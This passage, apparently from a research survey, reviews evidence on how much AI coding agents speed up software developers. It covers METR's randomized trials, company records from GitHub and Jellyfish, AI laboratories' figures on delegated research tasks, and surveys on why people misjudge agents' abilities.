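METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Some of the projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the raw results but warns against relying on them.

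| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer results are consistent with no effect. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) complains that people were already quoting the 18% as a finding that AI now makes developers faster, which METR had not claimed.

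The statistical evidence for a change between the trials is stronger than the evidence for the speedup itself. On a logarithmic scale, the shift from 19% slower to 18% faster is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But this calculation treats the two groups as comparable, and the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who didn't.

The tasks had changed too. METR (2026) lists several ways in which the newer data went wrong:

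- More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks, to avoid having to do them by hand.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with that.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip went against AI. One finished none of those tasks.
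- People who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

One developer admitted to avoiding any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. A few such omissions can greatly change the measured time saving. For example, a hypothetical developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. If AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, it saves 20 of the 100 hours (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 8). If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial measures a saving of 5% rather than 20%.

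METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. This argument depends partly on the developers' own expectations, and the first trial showed how wrong those can be. The developers who refuse to work without AI may be the ones most mistaken about how much it helps.

A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives METR some support on this point. It estimates a speedup of 6% over all tasks but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore partly predict where AI would help, and the tasks they held back would probably have shown larger gains. The reanalysis also estimates a 25% speedup for the developer who gained the most.

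METR concludes, largely from conversations with the participants, that developers were probably more sped up in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. That reading is reasonable, because the follow-up makes it unlikely that the 19% slowdown still applied by the end of 2025 but leaves the size of the gain almost completely uncertain.

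### Comparing two models instead

If developers won't work without AI, a trial can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run as fast as possible.

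People using Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours. METR reports this as a speedup of 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

This design avoids most of the follow-up's problems. No developer has to work without AI, and because METR chooses the task, developers can't hold back the ones that suit AI best. The design also tests whether a newer model is worth switching to. As *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out, earlier randomized field experiments couldn't show this because they compared having AI with not having it.

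The 1.8 compares people's speed with Fable 5 to their speed with Opus 4.6, not to their speed without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 slowed them down to 0.8 times their speed by hand, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.4 times as fast. The pilot can't distinguish between these cases.

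The 1.8 figure also depends on how progress slows over the eight hours. Optimization often brings large gains early and very little later. If the Opus 4.6 users had stopped improving after five hours, the Fable 5 users would have been only about half an hour ahead of them, but the calculation would still give 1.8.

The task suits agents well because a script's running time is easy to measure and an agent can try one change after another without asking anyone. By contrast, the developers in 2025 were working in code full of unwritten rules. The pilot was meant to test the method, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main research. It's the best randomized evidence on 2026 models so far, but it doesn't justify expecting a new model to nearly double the speed of ordinary programming.

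### Why the question is getting harder to answer

METR has considered other ways to keep a no-AI comparison workable, and each has a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would stop them from picking tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Fixed tasks would solve the selection problem, but developers would lack the years of familiarity that probably mattered so much in 2025.

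The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes dropping the group that works without AI. Researchers would estimate once how long 50 fixed tasks take an unaided person, then pay engineers to do them with each new model, for roughly $10,000 per model. At that price, they could repeat the study often and see how working time changes from one model to the next. The measured speedup over working without AI would depend on the accuracy of the original estimates, and human times for long tasks are already a problem for METR's time horizons.

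Even in a perfect trial, researchers would have to choose which work to compare. METR distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. With an agent, the hotel's programmer might build the floor-plan page in a day instead of a month by hand, a speedup of about 20 times. But as with the ports to Rust, this saves no wages if nobody would otherwise have done the job.

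Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR began its follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then, Opus 4.5 had changed how people such as Willison worked.

The early trial showed that experienced developers can use a tool for weeks and believe it saves them time when it actually slows them down. Better models don't undo that finding about people's judgment, so a developer's report of working twice as fast still needs a measurement to support it. No randomized trial has yet measured developers' speed with the agents of late 2026 against their speed working by hand.

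## Records from companies and AI laboratories

The randomized trials of agents have involved a few dozen developers doing one timed task after another. Companies' records cover hundreds of thousands of developers over several years and can show whether extra code ends up in finished software. But agents weren't assigned to these developers at random, so researchers have to construct a fair comparison afterward.

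In these records, developers with agents write far more code but finish only somewhat more software. AI laboratories have also begun to publish how often agents complete jobs for the laboratories' own researchers. These jobs are much shorter than METR's time horizon would suggest.

### Making a fair comparison without a coin flip

Suppose a developer averages 10 commits a week (a commit is a saved batch of related changes) and 18 after adopting an agent. A similar developer without the agent goes from 10 to 12 over the same number of weeks. The estimated effect of the agent is the first developer's gain of 8 minus the second's gain of 2, which is 6 commits a week, or 60% of the starting rate. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

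The estimate measures the agent's effect only if the first developer's commits would also have risen by about 2 without the agent. This assumption fails if people install an agent because they are about to start a big project, since the project would have raised their commits anyway.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) apply the method to more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's confidential data on who used GitHub Copilot. They match each adopter with a developer who submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI today may use it privately.

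To check for the big-project problem, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two non-AI tools. Commits jumped when developers subscribed to GitHub Pro or started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Most of the jump soon disappeared, but Docker users were still making 23% more commits after five to seven months. Even if all of that 23% is bias, it is far below the 109% they find for interactive agents. However, because the comparison year is earlier, anything else that made developers busier between 2024 and 2025 would also count as an effect of AI.

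Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, instead compare whole companies that adopted early with those that adopted later or not at all. They assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. They argue that the timing of adoption depends a lot on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which has little to do with how fast a company is growing. This is plausible, but a company that approves new tools quickly may also be better at other things.

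### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own machine, work while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task independently and then submit a pull request. The table gives the estimated increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

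| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The paper's headline figures come from rounding the commits row: 40% for autocomplete, 140% for interactive agents and 180% for autonomous agents. The 180% figure falls to 50% for projects and 30% for releases, the numbered versions that developers publish for others to use. Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they can't publish releases themselves.

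The 180% is a sum of estimates for different groups of developers, and no single group was observed going through all three steps. The autocomplete figure comes from developers who subscribed in 2022, and the agent figures come from developers who adopted agents in 2025, many of whom probably had autocomplete already.

The 109% increase is also an average of percentages, which gives a hobbyist the same weight as a professional. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, but by only 62% in the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Weighting the four quarters by their number of commits gives an increase of roughly 70% in total commits.

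Commits rose by an estimated 199% with Claude Code, 94% with Codex and 43% with GitHub's interactive agent. Different kinds of developers chose each product, and Demirer and colleagues say that their method can't separate the effect of the harness from these differences between developers, so the estimates can't be used to rank harnesses.

Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the tool's effect fell, stayed level for months, and then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete had no such rise, and the model behind autocomplete didn't change during that period. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Claude Code's increased effectiveness was due more to better models than to practice. Claude Code itself also changed over those months, but Liu and Han's test of a year-old release suggests that those changes mattered less than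 the better models.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before coding agents to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

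Demirer and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they take this as evidence that the extra apps hardly reach anyone. If the number of apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that find a small audience still rises by a third (0.14 × 2 / 0.21 ≈ 1.33). The flat total is stronger evidence, although the researchers can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people just haven't found them.

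### How a weak link absorbs the gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with an old idea in economics, that the weakest link limits a chain of tasks. Suppose the hotel's programmer uses an agent to write twice as many changes to the booking program, but the owner still tries out every change before guests see it. If the owner has no more time than before, the hotel won't get twice as many improvements.

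How much a company benefits from cheaper code depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With an elasticity of 0.25, code and human checking have to be used in nearly fixed proportions, so if code became 10% cheaper relative to checking, a company would use only about 2.5% more code per hour of checking.

In the model, each stage combines work from the stage before with human effort. If the incoming work grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of:

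[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and θ is the weight of the incoming work. Demirer and colleagues get the best fit with σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, which makes ρ equal to −3. If the hotel's programmer doubles the number of changes, the output of the next stage is:

(0.75 × 2⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.43

So twice as much code gives 43% more output. The next table keeps θ at 0.75 and varies the elasticity.

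| Elasticity of substitution | Output if incoming work doubles | Output if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 (best fit) | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 5.62 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.75 | 7.75 |

At 0.25, even an infinite amount of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. The gain shrinks again at every later stage that people do unaided, from 43% to 25% and then 17%.

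The 0.25 estimate is tentative because Demirer and colleagues fitted it only to the six effects of autocomplete and assumed that every stage from code to release has the same two values. They call the model highly stylized. With agents, commits and pull requests rose more than the model predicts from the extra code, presumably because agents also help with those stages. The stage that limits output can therefore change as tools take over more of the work.

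What the researchers count may also explain part of the shrinkage. A team that releases a new version every month will still release twelve a year if each contains twice as many features. Since agents tend to write longer code for the same job, the 741% at the top of the chain surely exaggerates the gain. Evidence of work piling up would strengthen the case for the weak link.

### The review queue in 718 companies

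Chen and Stratton come closer to seeing it. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company that helps businesses track what their engineers do. The data cover about 300 million work events at 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tickets in Jira, a program teams use to list jobs and mark them finished.

After a company adopted agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and submitted 23% more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants had smaller effects (12%, 9% and 5%), of which only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

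To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved tickets, which teams close once the code is in use, and completed groups of tickets that make up a whole feature or project. Both rose slightly after companies adopted agents, but not by enough to distinguish from no change. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Teams could have been finishing bigger tickets instead of more of them, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each ticket would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

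An upper limit of 12% is compatible with a real benefit. For a company with 100 engineers, finishing 10% more work would be like adding ten engineers, and this study could not reliably distinguish an increase of that size from no increase. However, the result makes it very unlikely that finished work grew as fast as code.

The obstacle was code review. With agents, reviews took longer, more pull requests needed revision and reviewers left more comments. Total review time is the number of pull requests multiplied by the time each one takes, so increases in both compound. For example, a hypothetical team that reviews 100 pull requests a month at 30 minutes each spends 50 hours on review. If agents raise the number to 123, and each review takes 33 minutes because there is more to correct, the team needs about 68 hours. With only 50 hours available, it would review 91 pull requests, fewer than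 before it had agents.

This fits METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Someone has to review the patches to find the ones to reject, so a company could gain more by making its agents' changes easier to review than by having them write more.

### Why the two studies' numbers differ so much

Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised commits by 109%, while Chen and Stratton found that agents raised them by 20%. Much of the gap comes from who counts as an adopter. Demirer and colleagues follow individuals from the first sign that they used a tool, while Chen and Stratton measure everyone at a company that has adopted one. In an earlier analysis for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated adoption of AI tools from the day a company began using a business license. They say their figures are probably lower because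 they include engineers who don't use the agent. If a third of a company's engineers use it and their commits rise by 60%, the company's total rises by only 20%.

The kind of work matters too. Many of the GitHub developers write code in public projects only occasionally, and a person who makes one commit a fortnight can easily double that. Company engineers spend much of the week on meetings, planning and review, and the GitHub study found smaller effects for busier people. The comparison groups also differ. Engineers at companies that haven't officially adopted AI may be using it anyway, which would make Chen and Stratton's estimates too low.

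The two studies' results are closer for finished work, where interactive agents raised releases by 20% in one study and finished tickets by at most 12% in the other. For autocomplete, the 36% rise in commits is within the margin of error of the 26% rise in completed tasks that randomized trials found, which gives some support to the GitHub method.

In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says developers report doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". These reports may well be accurate for writing code, even at a company that finishes hardly any more projects than before.

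### Jobs that AI researchers hand over

The laboratories that build the models are among the heaviest users of coding agents. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company grouped the tasks that its researchers had delegated by how long each would take a person, and estimated how many the agents finished without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results:

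| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The researchers chose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people learning what agents are good at.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on a model during training, but failed 75% of complex programming jobs on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

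In October, Google published figures on its staff's use of AI alongside its model Gemini 4 Argon. Naam uses these figures and OpenAI's to calculate a time horizon for each company at 80% success. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research, but that people remain involved and the research as a whole has not sped up significantly.

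### Are the benchmark trends wrong?

METR's longest time horizon for a public model is 27 hours, far longer than the 9 or 12 minutes. Naam argues that METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, badly overstate what agents can do in real research and how fast they are improving. One such forecast is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research.

Naam compares the laboratories' figures with benchmark horizons in two ways. The first uses a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The second compares each company's figure with an estimate for the same model at 80% success, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam reconstructed all of these benchmark horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR didn't measure any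 of them directly.

The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured is a horizon at 50% success. The rough equivalent at 80% success is 5 hours, which is 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 33 times Google's 9 minutes. These ratios are therefore fairer than 133 and 177, though the gap is still very large.

OpenAI's percentages also allow a rough comparison at 50%. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two groups of tasks (on a scale of doublings), and draw METR's kind of curve through them. Between those points, each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.46 in October. Extending the curve gives these horizons:

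| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% row is far outside the data, which start at two hours, but the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is only about 12 times OpenAI's horizon.

The growth rates differ even more than the levels. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling every five months. METR's doubles every 3.6 months and would have grown almost fourfold in the same period. OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam's claim that real-world progress is far slower than the trend therefore holds at 80% success but is much weaker at 50%.

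A few impossible tasks could produce exactly this pattern, and Naam discusses such tasks among the objections to the argument. Suppose 15% of the jobs that researchers delegate can't succeed, however short they are, because the idea is wrong or the agent lacks permission to use a file. To reach 80% overall, the agent then has to succeed on 94% of the rest (0.80 / 0.85). If success falls with task length as steeply as in the earlier example of a 10-hour horizon, this would cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to two thirds. Better models would not help with the impossible tasks, so the 80% horizon would stay short for as long as people kept delegating them.

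The two kinds of horizon are also based on different people's working times. METR times outsiders, while OpenAI probably rates tasks by how long they would take its own researchers, who know the code well. This difference alone could explain the entire 12-fold gap at 50%, since the maintainers of METR's code were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders. However, that range comes from only a handful of problems, so the explanation remains tentative.

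Grading also differs. An agent at OpenAI has to satisfy a researcher's real request, including anything the researcher forgot to mention, rather than pass a program's check. The task doesn't count as an unassisted success if somebody steps in, although a one-sentence correction after ten minutes could be enough for the agent to finish the job.

Naam is right that nobody should read 27 hours as the length of job to hand over to an agent at work, but the laboratories' figures don't show that METR's trend is wrong. They measure insiders' time on untidy work at a high success rate, and each of these differences from METR's measurements shortens the horizon.

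### Useful at 46%

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. By the rule from the hotel programmer's two-hour job, an agent saves time if describing the task, waiting and checking take less time than its success rate multiplied by the time the job takes by hand. For a three-hour job with a 46% success rate, the limit is 83 minutes (0.46 × 180). A researcher who can write the request in ten minutes and recognize a bad result in twenty should hand the job over, even though it is more than ten times as long as the 80% horizon.

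Waiting also wastes little of a researcher's time if they do something else in the meantime. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. The typical researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at customer prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before.

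The time agents spend running doesn't measure their output, and OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and of agents' poor judgment about research. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (10 / 6). This estimate is based on respondents' beliefs, and METR's first trial is a reason not to treat it as a measurement.

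People at OpenAI still make most of the large decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI analysis that sorted agents' work into six phases of research. Between January and August 2026, agents did more and more of the programming and experiments, but little high-level planning. They also took over some of the troubleshooting that support staff used to do, which saves time but doesn't complete any long task.

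Anthropic measures how much of its research work Claude leads, meaning it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, weighted by the time the work would take people. Claude supplied some of the ratings. A task can count as led by Claude even if a person steps in several times, so the 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

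METR has looked for an effect of AI assistance on results instead of activity. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The estimate had no comparison group, and Anthropic withheld much of the most informative evidence from the public version. A month earlier, Google had concluded that its own research had not sped up significantly. The companies may really differ, or performance on clearly defined tasks may be improving faster than research as a whole.

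The company data end in March 2026, before the release of models such as Claude Fable 5. If newer agents make fewer mistakes, reviewers will send back less work, and companies could finish more even if their agents write no more code than before.

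## Why people misjudge what coding agents can do

Some developers say an agent does a day's work in minutes. Others tried AI once, got a wrong answer and decided it can't program. Both groups may be describing their experience accurately, because they used different models and setups on different jobs, but few of them timed the work.

People underrate coding agents for some reasons and overrate them for others, and the same person can do both. The hotel's programmer, for example, might dismiss agents after getting a bad answer in a chat window. After trying one and watching it write a room planner in an afternoon, the programmer might then overrate it by forgetting how much of the design was their own.

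### Surveys of use and trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, which drew 30,903 responses, 62% of those asked were favorable toward using AI in their work. The survey also asked how far they trust its output:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
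| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow counts 87% of respondents as having some trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier. That 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks, so part of the increase may come from the answer options. Our World in Data points out that the respondents aren't a random sample of developers, since frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

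The most popular answer is also weak evidence of what people think agents can do, because it makes sense to trust output that is easy to verify whether an agent succeeds 30% or 95% of the time.

Surveys of how much time developers save with AI seem to conflict. The software company Atlassian found that the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, reports in *AI in engineering* that developers save more time every quarter. Both could be right, because the average can rise while fewer people report very large savings.

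Atlassian's older figure is hard to reconcile with company records. If 68% of developers save at least ten hours a week, the average saving is at least 6.8 hours, or 17% of a 40-hour week. A team that spent all of that time on the same work would finish about 20% more (1 / 0.83 ≈ 1.20), but Chen and Stratton's data rule out a rise of more than 12% at companies with agents. The newer figure of 26% implies a rise of at least 7%, which their data allow. The comparison is rough because the companies differ and people may spend the saved hours on other things. Developers may also now be comparing today's AI with last year's rather than with working by hand.

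None of these surveys compared people's answers with measured performance. METR's first trial did, and the developers who took part overrated AI. They believed it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Evidence that people underrate agents comes mainly from forecasts.

### A forecast that looked too low within two months

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model could then complete tasks of about five hours with a 50% success rate. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, a trend that implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Recent growth looked faster, so Cotra raised the guess to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

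In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. The estimate was imprecise, but the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. By March 5 Cotra found it hard to believe that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

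The January forecast now looks better than the March one. In November, METR's figure for the best public models was 27 hours, close to the original median and far below 100. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had switched to harder tasks by then. A model released in the last weeks of the year could also still raise the figure. But even the top of the range implied by ErnestScribbler's check, about 62 hours, is well below 100.

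Cotra's experience is often a useful warning against assuming slow progress, and also against revising a forecast too much after one surprising release.

### Old models and old impressions

Most people who judge agents have followed the subject far less closely than Cotra. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in a post on April 9, 2026, that two groups were talking past each other. Vaughan's *The AI Capability Gap* explains that one group had tried a free or outdated model, often the free version of ChatGPT, and still judged AI by its mistakes. The other group paid for the newest agents, used them for technical work and saw them finish programming jobs that would normally take days or weeks.

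Willison (2026) gives an example of how easily people can end up in the first group. In April, ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much weaker model than OpenAI's best, with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024, though many people would expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the company's smartest. Someone who laughed at its answers was judging a model from an older generation, and nothing in the conversation made that obvious.

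Even an impression of the best model soon goes out of date. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). The table compares this with the slower growth on jobs that OpenAI's researchers delegate, where the horizon at 50% success doubled roughly every five months.

| Age of the impression | Growth since then, checkable tasks | Growth since then, OpenAI's delegated jobs |
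|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 5 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 12 times |

The tenfold figure may be somewhat high. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in November 2025, and the best public model a year later had a horizon of 27 hours, about five times as long. METR measured the two on different tasks, so five to ten times is a reasonable range.

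Some impressions of agents also go out of date faster than others. The belief, formed a year ago, that agents can't attempt long jobs is now badly out of date. But OpenAI's horizon at 80% success barely moved between March and October, so someone who decided a year ago that agents can't be left alone with a job that has to be right may still be correct.

Karpathy described what he saw on social media and did not measure how many people hold outdated views. The surveys do show that regular use of agents is recent. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, still a minority of respondents.

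Vaughan suggests that companies hold back because a leader had a mediocre experience with a consumer product. That surely happens, but in the same April survey, senior executives were more likely than developers to use agents daily (50% compared with 40%). An executive who builds prototypes with an agent may be more likely to overrate it than to dismiss it.

### Judging an agent by a chat window

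A person can use the newest model in a chatbot without ever trying a coding agent. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users use coding agents and 63% use chatbots. The groups overlap, but about a third of these AI users apparently don't use a coding agent.

The model in the chat window had seen only one function when it gave the hotel's programmer a wrong fix, and it could not find the file with the UTC setting. Access to the rest of the project may matter more than the ability to run code, at least for a very strong model. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5 solved nearly as many hard tasks without a command line as with one, but it could still read and edit every file.

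People can make the same mistake when they use an agent. A company might install one, block it from the test server for security reasons and leave half of the documentation on a system it can't reach. Its programmers would be right that the agent does badly there, but they couldn't tell from this how well it would do with proper access. The choice among the main harnesses matters much less, usually changing the pass rate by under 5 points.

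### Knowing the subject

Two people with the same agent and the same access can still get different results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them.

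Expertise here means knowledge of the task at hand, not general programming skill. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by specifying exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce.

The model also judged whether each session succeeded. "Verified" success also required concrete evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic then compared sessions from people in similar occupations, matching them by kind of work, estimated value, subject and month.

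| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after something went wrong | 60% | 80–81% |

Novices saw complete failure in 23% of their sessions, nearly three times as often as people who knew the subject. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code or success, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. Novices who report that agents often fail are therefore right about their own sessions.

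Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, and experts do only modestly better than intermediates. Occupation makes little difference. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software professionals, though Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when they got what they wanted.

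The method probably exaggerates the effect of expertise on verified success. A user who asks for tests gets a higher expertise rating, and passing tests then count as verification. A user can also look more expert because the session went well, since they make fewer clumsy corrections when nothing breaks. The first problem affects partial success less, and the gap between expertise levels is proportionally smaller there. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterward, and it has an interest in finding that people outside software can use its product.

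Even so, people seem to get most of the benefit from a working knowledge of the problem. The hotel's owner, who knows that the guest stayed three nights and that guests pay per night, might get the billing bug fixed almost as often as the programmer would.

### Heavy users and the "capability overhang"

In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), OpenAI argues that most people ask too little of AI. It defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how most people use them. Its main evidence comes from subscribers to ChatGPT's $20 plan. A "power user", at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message, so much of the sevenfold gap comes from sending more messages.

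The finding describes usage, and OpenAI has no measure of what the heavy users achieved. Almost any product has some customers who use it several times as much as the median customer. Heavy users might be solving harder problems or retrying the same one, and light users might have correctly judged that they have little to gain. OpenAI cites a survey in which workers who use more advanced features report saving more time, but enthusiasm could lead workers both to use those features and to report larger savings.

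OpenAI expanded the claim as it repeated it. According to Fortune (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, described a similar gap, in which frontier users use "seven times the amount of intelligence". OpenAI's *AI for human agency* equates seven times the thinking with seven times the computing power, which OpenAI sells. heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, objects that more use would primarily benefit OpenAI and that the company treats reasoning tokens as a sign of productivity. Benedict Evans, an analyst quoted by Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet meet a clear need.

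Newer figures show a widening gap between companies. In OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work*, the top tenth of firms by usage generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Agents produce far more text than chats do, so the gap mostly reflects which firms have moved to agents.

The evidence supports a more modest argument, that people can't know what a tool does if they have never opened it. OpenAI found that 14% of active users on its enterprise plan had never used a reasoning model and 19% had never used data analysis. But the number of tokens people use is a poor guide to how well they understand a tool.

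### One result taken as typical

Agents are also hard to judge because their abilities are very uneven. Karpathy pointed out that the same company makes both the product that fails a silly question in a viral video and the one that spends an hour restructuring a whole code base. AI companies put much of their effort into programming because it is easy to check and businesses pay for it.

Agents' abilities are similarly uneven within programming. OpenAI's agents, for example, did far better at checking on training runs than at complex jobs on inference software. A developer who works on inference would therefore form a lower opinion of agents than a colleague who watches training runs.

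An agent's failure at one job is evidence about similar jobs. Suppose a programmer thinks an agent can do either 80% or 40% of such jobs, and considers both equally likely. After one failure, the 40% figure is three times as likely as the 80% figure (a 60% chance of failure against 20%), so it is reasonable for the programmer to become more doubtful. The mistake is to become equally doubtful about other kinds of work.

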